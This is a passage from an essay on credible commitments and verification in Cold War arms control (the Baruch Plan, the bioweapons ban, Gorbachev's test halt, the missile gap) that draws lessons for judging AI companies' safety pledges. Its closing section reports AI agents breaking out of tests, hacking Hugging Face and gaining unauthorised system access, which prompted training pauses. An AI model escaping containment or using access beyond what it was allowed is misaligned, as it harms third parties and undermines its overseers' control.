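Soviet archives show little sign that Moscow wanted an agreement. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces cables that Stalin and Molotov exchanged in late 1946. On 12 October a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that his government looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and he suggested adding a call for inspection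 bodies. Stalin approved the addition two days later. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was "certain" Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Historians disagree more about the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe report one view, which they associate with Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid*, that Baruch may have designed his plan as propaganda. In their own account, he was weakly committed to international control, thought his plan was the most that America could safely offer, and preferred no deal to a compromise. They also mention his vanity, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. *Truman Foreign Policy*, an essay by a historian of the traditional school, answers the revisionists' charge that the offer was "not altogether sincere" by saying that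 they "have not proved a single one of their points".

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "the Americans" as one speaker. Oppenheimer's group meant what it wrote in March. Truman was interested enough to let a proposal go forward, but by the middle of 1946 he had decided that concessions would not restrain Stalin. According to an OSTI history from the US Department of Energy, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report left out punishments to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch insisted on adding them. Baruch told the United Nations that it had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*). Seventeen days later, the US Navy watched an atomic bomb explode over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll.

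The Americans were also less willing to bargain because they overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said it would take twenty years, and he kept secret the information others needed to challenge him. A government that expected to keep its monopoly that long would give up a great deal by sharing it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

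In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the plan hopeless. The danger both sides had described was real, and their arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing biological weapons and destroy the ones it had, whatever other countries did. Both superpowers had advanced programmes by then, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). Nixon also backed a British draft treaty to ban such weapons, while promising to seek "necessary safeguards" (statement reproduced by the Meselson Archive).

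America stood to gain from a ban on biological weapons because it had thousands of nuclear warheads and didn't want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative. *Biological warfare*, a book review by Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb" a plausible motive. Secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a vast scale, so on this account Nixon was misleading other countries by signaling that the weapons weren't worth having. The review adds that he was under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam and could use some credit.

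The renunciation was genuine. The army destroyed its stocks, and part of its germ warfare laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland became a cancer research centre. But Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet programme who moved to America in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement at all and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden the work better. Germ weapons need no test range or giant shipyard, so the Soviets, whom America most needed to convince, could not have told an abandoned programme from one that had moved to another laboratory.

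The treaty that followed in 1972, the Biological Weapons Convention, did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, became one of the three governments that keep its official text, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons research, as David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand*. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A leading scientist from the weapons programme defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted its existence in 1992.

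Nixon lost less by going first than this history suggests, because he had already decided that America didn't need the weapons. Even so, the treaty did not prevent a large illegal programme, which Western governments suspected for years but could not prove.

### Dulles and suspicion that no evidence can change

A well-known American example of disbelief like Alibek's is that of John Foster Dulles, secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) coded thousands of assertions from Dulles's public statements for how hostile, strong and successful Dulles thought the Soviet Union was, and for whether he thought it good or bad. When Dulles saw less hostility, he also tended to see more weakness and failure, but his opinion of the Soviet system itself hardly changed. When Moscow announced in May 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men,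 Dulles said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

Political psychologists call this way of thinking the inherent bad faith model. A state presumes that its opponent is implacably hostile and dismisses any evidence otherwise as a propaganda ploy or a sign of weakness (WordDisk, *Inherent bad faith model*).

Someone who reasons this way can't consistently learn from hostile acts either. Suppose an observer is 80 per cent sure that a rival means harm, and thinks its next move is equally likely to be threatening or friendly. If a threat would make him 90 per cent sure, a friendly move has to bring him down to 70 per cent, because his possible later beliefs must average out to his current one. If he would stay at 80 per cent after a friendly move, a threat shouldn't change his mind either. The same applies to a critic of AI companies who regards a refusal to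 slow down as proof of bad faith and a decision to slow down as public relations.

Dulles may still have been right about the Soviet Union. Its leaders did want to save money in 1956, and anyone who assumed in 1972 that they would cheat on the germ weapons treaty would have been correct. Holsti's point was about how Dulles handled evidence. Dulles may also have been less rigid than Holsti thought. Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* finds that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union after Stalin died in 1953, though it took them until 1956.

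### Gorbachev stops testing

Mikhail Gorbachev met similar suspicion. In late July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985) reported that the halt would last at least until January and that critics were already calling it propaganda.

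The critics had reasons to doubt the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. American officials said that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests and could easily pause. A ban would also have obstructed American research on missile defence, some of which used nuclear explosions. When Gorbachev extended the halt in May 1986 and cited the Chernobyl disaster, a Western diplomat in Moscow called the extension "a rather naked attempt to take propaganda advantage", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning*. According to an American analysis in the Reagan Library, party leaders had given officials "tasks of information and propaganda work" about the halt, and the list of those present suggested that the campaign was aimed more at Soviet citizens than at foreigners.

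Propaganda can also be sincere, and the Soviet halt to nuclear testing lasted longer than a stunt needed to. The Soviet Union set off no nuclear explosions between late July 1985 and late February 1987. In that time the United States carried out 26 tests by the Soviet count, four of them unannounced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series*. *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, a Soviet document of 8 December 1986 in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, recommends announcing that Soviet tests would resume after the first American explosion of 1987. Soviet officials told the public the same thing that month, so in this instance the private plan matched the public statement.

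The halt became more persuasive when Gorbachev let foreigners check it. In October 1985 his adviser, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that a foreign group could put seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, around the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In an account written with colleagues, Cochran calls this "an astonishing reversal of Soviet government secrecy". He had helped organise the project for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. From July 1986 American and Soviet scientists worked together to set up three stations around the site, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Break With Secrecy, Let Foreigners View Main Nuclear Test Site*.

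The American government still refused to stop testing, saying that it had to keep its existing weapons reliable, a need that monitoring could not change. The Soviet Union also limited the monitoring. When it resumed testing in 1987, it told the American team to switch off its equipment for at least three days, according to Papers Past's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. The team could therefore use its seismometers to confirm a halt, but wasn't allowed to measure an explosion.

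The two governments went much further in the next two years. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*, by September 1987 they had agreed in principle to ban intermediate-range missiles and to begin talks on ending nuclear tests, and both called verification the key. The missile treaty that December required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. In 1988 each side's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. That December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return.

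Tanks leaving East Germany are a good index because satellites can count them and they can't attack from the Urals. Yet even these cuts didn't persuade everyone. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, said publicly that the Cold War wasn't over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble in the Western alliance. Observers may have disagreed because, as the political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues, leaders and intelligence agencies pay selective attention to different indicators of an adversary's intentions. She found that leaders such as Ronald Reagan relied heavily on personal impressions of the other side, while intelligence analysts concentrated on its military forces.

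### Who goes first, and who can check

The order in which each side had to give things up helps explain which of these proposals worked. Self-interest doesn't, since every proposer had something to gain. Suppose two rivals each agree to give up 100 units of something valuable. If one gives up all 100 first, the other could cheat and leave it 100 behind. If they take turns, 10 units at a time, neither is ever more than 10 behind.

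The Washington treaty came close to this. All the navies scrapped ships over the same eighteen months, and if one government had cheated, the others would have had years to respond before it could launch a new battleship. In 1946 each side asked the other to surrender its main advantage at the start. An earlier American draft had tried to reduce the problem by letting later stages begin before earlier ones were complete. But a monopoly on the bomb is hard to divide into small steps, especially when the two sides disagree about how much each step is worth.

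Gorbachev got around the problem another way, by first giving up things he could do without. He could resume testing whenever he liked, as he eventually did, and his army was large enough to spare 500,000 men. Such concessions limit the risk to the side that makes them, but a suspicious rival will also notice how little that side has given up.

The agreements that lasted also gave each side a way to check the other without taking its word. Checking was easy in the 1920s because battleships are enormous. For the bomb, Zaidi and Dafoe describe a trade-off that may have been impossible to resolve in 1946. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed Soviet targets to them, and Stalin would have regarded it as a threat to his state's survival. Oppenheimer's group hoped to reduce the need for inspection by "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which meant mixing in material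 to make it useless for bombs, but the technique doesn't work reliably. The seismometers at Semipalatinsk avoided much of this problem because they could detect nuclear tests but revealed little else.

The 1987 missile treaty shows what inspection can add. Inspectors watched the plants for thirteen years until 2001. The United States later concluded that Russia had been testing a banned missile since 2008, and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge. The end of inspections is only one possible reason the treaty collapsed, because relations between the two countries had also become much worse.

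In all five cases, verification may be partly a sign of goodwill and only partly a cause of success, because governments that intend to keep an agreement accept inspectors more readily. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better procedures would have saved the 1946 negotiations, because neither side wanted a deal enough. If willingness explains much of the link between verification and success, how a government responds to a request for inspection is good evidence of whether it means what it proposes. For example, Gorbachev let Americans bring their instruments to a Soviet test site, while Stalin merely accepted the word "inspection" in a resolution.

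### Where companies differ from states

AI companies operate under governments that can make them all obey a rule on the same day and punish those that don't. Who goes first therefore matters less for a law than for a treaty. It still matters for voluntary promises and for competition with companies in countries where the law doesn't apply.

Limits on AI are harder to check than limits on arms in some ways. Zaidi and Dafoe say that nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AI partly because a nuclear test or a missile deployment is easier to detect than progress in AI. They add that AI is already valuable throughout the economy and that private firms are developing it. The US Navy could prove that it had given up the *Washington* by sinking it, but a company that deleted a dangerous model couldn't easily prove that it hadn't kept a copy. The Semipalatinsk monitors are a closer parallel to embedded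 evaluators, outside examiners who have almost as much access inside an AI company as an employee. The monitors could work only as long as their hosts allowed it, and their hosts made them stop when there was an explosion to measure.

The biggest difference between these proposals and AI legislation is that a treaty needs the consent of the rivals it would bind. Hughes's proposal favoured the United States, but it needed the agreement of Britain and Japan, and Japan got a concession on Pacific bases in exchange for a smaller fleet. Stalin could refuse Baruch's terms. When a large AI company asks Congress for a rule, a start-up that the rule would hurt has no veto. It can lobby, but it may not have the money to do so effectively. A self-serving detail that a rival government would have struck out of a treaty can therefore survive in a law unless legislators look for it themselves.

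## Experts with a stake in the nuclear debates

Legislators usually need experts to help them find self-serving details in a technical rule, and experts have interests too. In the Cold War, most nuclear weapons experts worked for the laboratories that designed the weapons, the armed services that wanted them or the agencies that counted the enemy's. They disagreed bitterly and often in secret, but historians can now compare much of what they told their governments with what turned out to be true.

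### The Chicago scientists

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory, at the University of Chicago, sent the secretary of war a secret warning titled *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems*. It is better known as the Franck Report, after the committee's chairman, the physicist James Franck. The scientists wrote that America could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the basic facts. Without effective international control, they expected an arms race to begin as soon as America revealed the weapon. They also wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on an inhabited city, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

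They had little to gain by writing this. The laboratory's main job was finished, which, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011), gave them more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos had. They may, however, have wanted a say in peacetime policy and an end to military secrecy, since many physicists campaigned for both after the war.

Officials considered the warning but did not change their plans. Four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then collected 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman to hold back. General Groves, whose agents had followed Szilard for years without finding any disloyalty, let the petition sit for a week, and Truman probably never saw it.

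Franck's committee guessed that other countries would need three or four years to catch up, and the first Soviet test came four years later. Groves, who knew at least as many secrets, had usually said twenty years. The committee was right partly because spies at Los Alamos had passed the American design to Moscow, a reason it had not given. The spying probably saved Soviet scientists a year or two. Nobody can check the committee's advice about a demonstration in the same way, because the government never held one.

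### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test started an argument about whether America should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons programme. In October 1949 all eight members present opposed a crash effort. Six wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide", and the other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Yet the committee thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. Listeners had good reason to believe that estimate because it weakened the committee's own case.

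The physicists Edward Teller and Robert Oppenheimer, who were on opposite sides of the hydrogen bomb debate, could each accuse the other of defending his own creation. Teller lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb. He had worked on the idea since 1942, and a crash programme would put it at the centre of American defence. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, which Teller had pressed for and later directed. Oppenheimer had a reputation to protect as the maker of the fission bomb, and he wanted to use the country's limited reactor capacity to make more fission weapons.

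Truman sided with Teller in January 1950. Within months the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that Teller's design needed far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed, and would probably fizzle anyway. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different design, and Oppenheimer dropped his technical objections. Its first full test, in November 1952, released about ten megatons. Both the committee's doubts about the original design and Teller's belief that someone could find a better one had proved correct.

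No calculation could show whether Stalin would have held back from building a hydrogen bomb if America had. Andrei Sakharov, who began working on the Soviet bomb in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov later became a champion of disarmament, so he had no obvious reason to favor Teller's side of the argument.

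### Oppenheimer's motives on trial

In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the senior aide to the congressional committee on atomic energy, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and a three-man board began hearings the following April. The charges cited both his communist associations before the war and his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The commission's lawyer asked Oppenheimer, who had helped build the atomic bomb used on Hiroshima, when he had developed moral convictions against the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified that he thought Oppenheimer was loyal, but would feel "more secure if public matters would rest in other hands".

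All three board members found Oppenheimer loyal. Two still voted against restoring his clearance, partly because they found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The commission upheld the result four to one, but it based its decision on his character and associations and said it had not relied on his opinions about the bomb. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision because the process had been flawed.

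Oppenheimer admitted to the board that in 1943 he had told security officers a false story about an attempt to get information for the Soviet Union. That was a reason to be careful with any claim that depended on his word alone. But his committee's 1949 advice had rested on physics that Ulam could check by hand and on a moral argument that anyone could weigh. The bomb had also exploded by 1954, which settled whether it could be built, regardless of Oppenheimer's motives.

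### The missile gap

The argument over Soviet missiles left a better numerical record. It grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA study *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers at a Moscow air show. US Air Force analysts assumed that the factory had built about twice that many and made planes in batches of ten, and concluded that the Soviet Union could have about 500 within a few years.

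A CIA team of economists under Edward Proctor found that the numbers painted on the planes' tails ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building planes in batches of five, so the Air Force's estimate of its output was about twice the real figure. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. Then, in late 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Analysts dropped the big bomber forecast but, according to Kaplan, kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles.

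Howard Stoertz, a CIA estimator, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that the large differences between the agencies did not appear "right in the beginning", when they were estimating the earliest possible dates. According to the former intelligence official Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Defense Department did not switch from reporting what the Soviet Union could build to what it probably would build until January 1960. Predicting what it would build required judging Soviet intentions, which left much more room for wishful thinking.

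The Air Force ran America's bombers and long-range missiles. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, which would give the Air Force a bigger share of the defence budget and the Army and Navy a smaller one. The table shows how many ICBM launchers each group thought the Soviet Union had, or would have, in mid-1961. The first estimate comes from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the second from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the third from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

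| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | About 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "No more than a few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | No dissent | About 50 |

The true number in mid-1961 was four, according to later CIA analysis that Bird and Bird reprint.

The services disagreed more about later years, for which they had less evidence. In February 1960, the Air Force's estimate for mid-1961 was within the range everyone accepted, but for mid-1963 it predicted 640 launchers, while the majority predicted 350 to 450. By August, the Air Force expected 700, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200, according to a footnote to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91.

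Other people gained from high numbers too. Colonel Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made America's Atlas missile. In August 1958 he and his former boss, Senator Stuart Symington, who was preparing to run for president, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that his staff was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Dulles had investigators check, and they again found only six ICBM tests. Lanphier objected that a company like his needed at least twenty tests before it could call a missile reliable, so six could not be right if the Soviet Union was about to deploy hundreds of missiles. His reasoning was sound, but the count was correct, and over the next few months Dulles's staff realised that the forecast of hundreds of missiles must be wrong.

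Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had his own reason to exaggerate. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Thielmann, Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. In June 1959 CIA analysts accepted as fact his claim that mass production had begun.

American analysts could find no deployed Soviet missiles. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that deploying 500 would take up to half a million construction workers, and he saw no sign of such a workforce. The Air Force guarded its list of suspected launch sites, and other agencies had to press for it. When an interagency group checked about 95 locations in the spring of 1960, it could confirm only the known test range. The Army's intelligence chief argued that this absence of evidence was itself evidence, and that his colleagues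 were overestimating because they ignored it. Most of them thought they had not looked in enough places, since spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. A CIA talking paper in the agency's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) later acknowledged that estimators had refused to treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment as a sign that there was none.

That position was defensible until satellites could search the rest. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy flights had. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, said that the missile gap was a hoax. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missile sites were most likely. They identified only a few sites, most of them unfinished, and cut their estimate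 to between 10 and 25 launchers. They also forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the actual number.

Even then the Air Force held out for about 50, partly because it thought the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial missile force. The Navy's low numbers had proved the most accurate, but it wrongly thought the evidence pointed against missiles at Plesetsk in northern Russia, which turned out to be the only operational base for the first Soviet ICBM.

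The Air Force gave the highest estimates and the Army and Navy the lowest, as their interests would predict. But those interests don't explain why every forecast made in 1960 was far too high, or why the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, gave a higher figure than the CIA in June 1961. Thielmann thinks it is hard to be sure of the Air Force's motives, though it clearly benefited. Its officers may well have believed their numbers, as the litigants in Babcock's experiments believed theirs.

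### Hidden explosions and the test ban

A ban on nuclear tests would be hard to enforce if a country could secretly test underground. In the late 1950s Teller said it could. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, thought instruments could detect most secret tests. Both had something at stake. Teller's laboratory designed weapons and would have much less to do under a ban. Bethe had headed a panel for President Eisenhower on whether a ban was practical, and had publicly supported one.

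The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for building the weapons, hurt its side's credibility. In September 1957 it set off a 1.7-kiloton bomb inside a mountain in Nevada, the first explosion there to be fully contained underground. It then announced that the blast had been detected no more than 250 miles away. The journalist I. F. Stone asked government seismologists, who told him that stations as far away as Alaska had recorded it. The commission corrected the figure to about 2,300 miles.

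Supporters of a ban also made a mistake. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that about 180 monitoring posts could usually distinguish explosions of five kilotons or more from earthquakes. They had relied heavily on that one Nevada test. More American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than expected, and American scientists concluded that the limit was closer to 20 kilotons.

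Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who had written a book with Teller, then found a way to cheat on a test ban. He calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity could shake the ground up to 300 times less than one packed tightly in rock. Bethe checked the theory and accepted it. In late 1959 he presented it to the Soviet delegation in Geneva, which embarrassed him because it implied that Americans expected the Russians to dig enormous holes to cheat. His endorsement was more persuasive than Teller's could have been, because it hurt the case for the test ban he supported.

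The government responded by paying for better seismology. During the 1960s American scientists installed about 120 standard seismic stations around the world, and seismologists learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing waves that travel through the earth with waves that travel along its surface. In 1966 they tested Latter's idea by setting off a small bomb in a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in Mississippi salt. The cavity reduced the signal by a factor of about 70, much less than Latter's 300 but still a large reduction.

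This work came too late for the treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. In 2002 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a country testing secretly in an underground cavity could not be confident of hiding an explosion larger than one or two kilotons. Some tests could therefore escape detection, as Teller's side had argued, but monitoring could keep them small, which supported Bethe's side.

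Seismologists could not say whether such small tests mattered or whether a country needed to test its existing weapons. Washington insisted that testing them was necessary when it declined to join Gorbachev's halt to testing.

### Team B

The missile gap made American analysts wary of exaggeration, perhaps too wary. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that they had then underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than the missile gap had lasted, and that the "myth of invariable overestimation" had kept Americans from noticing. His criticism helped persuade President Ford's intelligence advisers to ask for an outside check on the CIA.

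In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders, known as Team B, study the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. The historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, on Soviet aims. Officials deliberately chose members who took a darker view than the CIA did. The panel said the agency had focused on counting weapons and neglected Soviet intentions. It also said Soviet leaders wanted superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

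Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official who studied the Team B exercise, concluded that nearly all of Team B's claims about particular weapons were wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. When Team B found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that the system might already be in service.

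Pavel Podvig explains in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the Soviet Union did greatly increase the number of warheads on its ICBMs, by putting several on each missile, and that America responded with a massive build-up. But the Soviet records he studied indicate that the missiles were too inaccurate to destroy America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Pipes's panel had a better case about doctrine, because Warsaw Pact plans released after the Cold War show that Soviet commanders prepared to use nuclear weapons early and in large numbers in a European war.

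The CIA's analysts had their past estimates to defend. Team B accused them of underestimating the Soviet Union, but a 1989 internal review found that from 1974 to 1986 the agency had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. An official who assumed that the truth lay between the two teams' estimates would often have overestimated the pace as well.

### Correcting for interest

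Averaging experts' estimates to correct for their interests can also give a badly wrong answer. In August 1960, the average of the Air Force, CIA, and combined Army and Navy forecasts for mid-1961 was 133 Soviet ICBM launchers, about 33 times the true number. Averaging can cancel biases that pull in opposite directions, but these experts all assumed that the Soviet Union would quickly deploy its first ICBM in large numbers. Similarly, averaging the views of AI executives and their critics won't correct a mistake that both sides make.

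Some of the measurements and calculations that ended these disputes came from people with a stake in them. The CIA and the Air Force ran the Corona satellites together while they were arguing about what the satellites would find. Bethe wanted a test ban when he checked Latter's calculations, and Ulam worked at the laboratory that was trying to build the hydrogen bomb. People could trust the results because rivals could examine the same photographs or repeat the same calculations. They had no such reason to trust the Air Force's private list of missile sites until the other agencies had seen it.

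## What the companies have given up

Outsiders can't see most of what AI companies know about their models, but they can see some of what the companies do about it. Since 2019 OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld models and interrupted training, and OpenAI has put off a share offering, citing safety each time. In most of these cases, the company either gave up little or also had commercial reasons for its decision.

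### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several passable paragraphs of English, but held back the full version for fear of "malicious applications". It published larger versions in stages. By the time it released the full one that November, two researchers from Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 now looks harmless.

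OpenAI gave up little by delaying GPT-2's full release, because it had nothing to sell in 2019. Some researchers called the delay a publicity stunt, while OpenAI called it an experiment in responsible publication. The sceptics' case grew stronger when OpenAI set up a profit-making arm that March, took $1 billion from Microsoft in July, and in 2020 began selling access to GPT-3 while keeping the model itself private. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is withholding a model to protect the public or to charge for access.

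Anthropic probably gave up far more with its first delay. It trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became a household name, while Claude reached the public only in March 2023. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote the CSET report on costly signals, which praised Anthropic's restraint. Altman complained to her about the report, so he evidently thought the comparison with Anthropic would make readers think less of OpenAI.

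At the time, nobody outside Anthropic verified its reasons for withholding its chatbot, and a small company might have struggled to serve millions of users anyway. Still, a company that cared only about money would have had a strong reason to launch first, and Anthropic gave up that chance before the public knew the chatbot existed. OpenAI also held back GPT-4 for about seven months of testing, but it gave up much less because it released ChatGPT in the meantime.

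### A pledge withdrawn and a model withheld

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to release a model it found too risky until it had adequate safeguards. It also promised to define its fourth level of precautions by the time a model needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level precautions without having fully defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had already changed how the levels worked.

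On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, later included this in a list of complaints about the company, and Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Anthropic may have decided that pausing alone achieves little if rivals carry on, and preferred to admit this rather than leave in place a promise it expected to break. A cynic would point out that Anthropic removed the clause, which could have halted its main business, about three months before it filed confidentially for a share offering.

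The pledge tied Anthropic's hands, in Quek's terms, but the company lost little by withdrawing it. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300 per cent, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Any pledge that an AI company can rewrite by itself therefore deserves little weight. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it finds itself "unable to sufficiently safeguard", but it decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient.

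In early April Anthropic said it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of the risk of cyberattacks. It gave access to selected organisations instead, and outside testers have since examined the model. Amodei counts this among the decisions he calls "very costly to us commercially". On 9 June, however, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it called a "Mythos-class" model. Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* (2026). The public waited about two months for most of what Mythos could do.

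Anthropic had other reasons to restrict Mythos. Victims of an attack might have sued, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity. Large models also need a lot of computing power, so a company short of chips loses less by restricting one. If Anthropic was short of chips in April, the shortage had probably eased by June, when it raised subscribers' weekly limits on its programming tool by 50%.

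Anthropic also made a less visible sacrifice that April. For about a month it froze all changes to the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, because it was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It found faults in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and paused most new product features. Anthropic described these measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. If few outsiders knew about the freeze in April, Anthropic was not doing it to win public approval. But faulty tasks also produce worse models, and the theft of a model would have badly hurt its business, so a company with only commercial concerns might have done the same.

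### The training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Both companies interrupted some of their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, mentions "great cost and delays" from the new security work and estimates that monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and most of its reinforcement learning had resumed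 by the end of August.

Toner called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that companies need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, also welcomed the pauses, but said in Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

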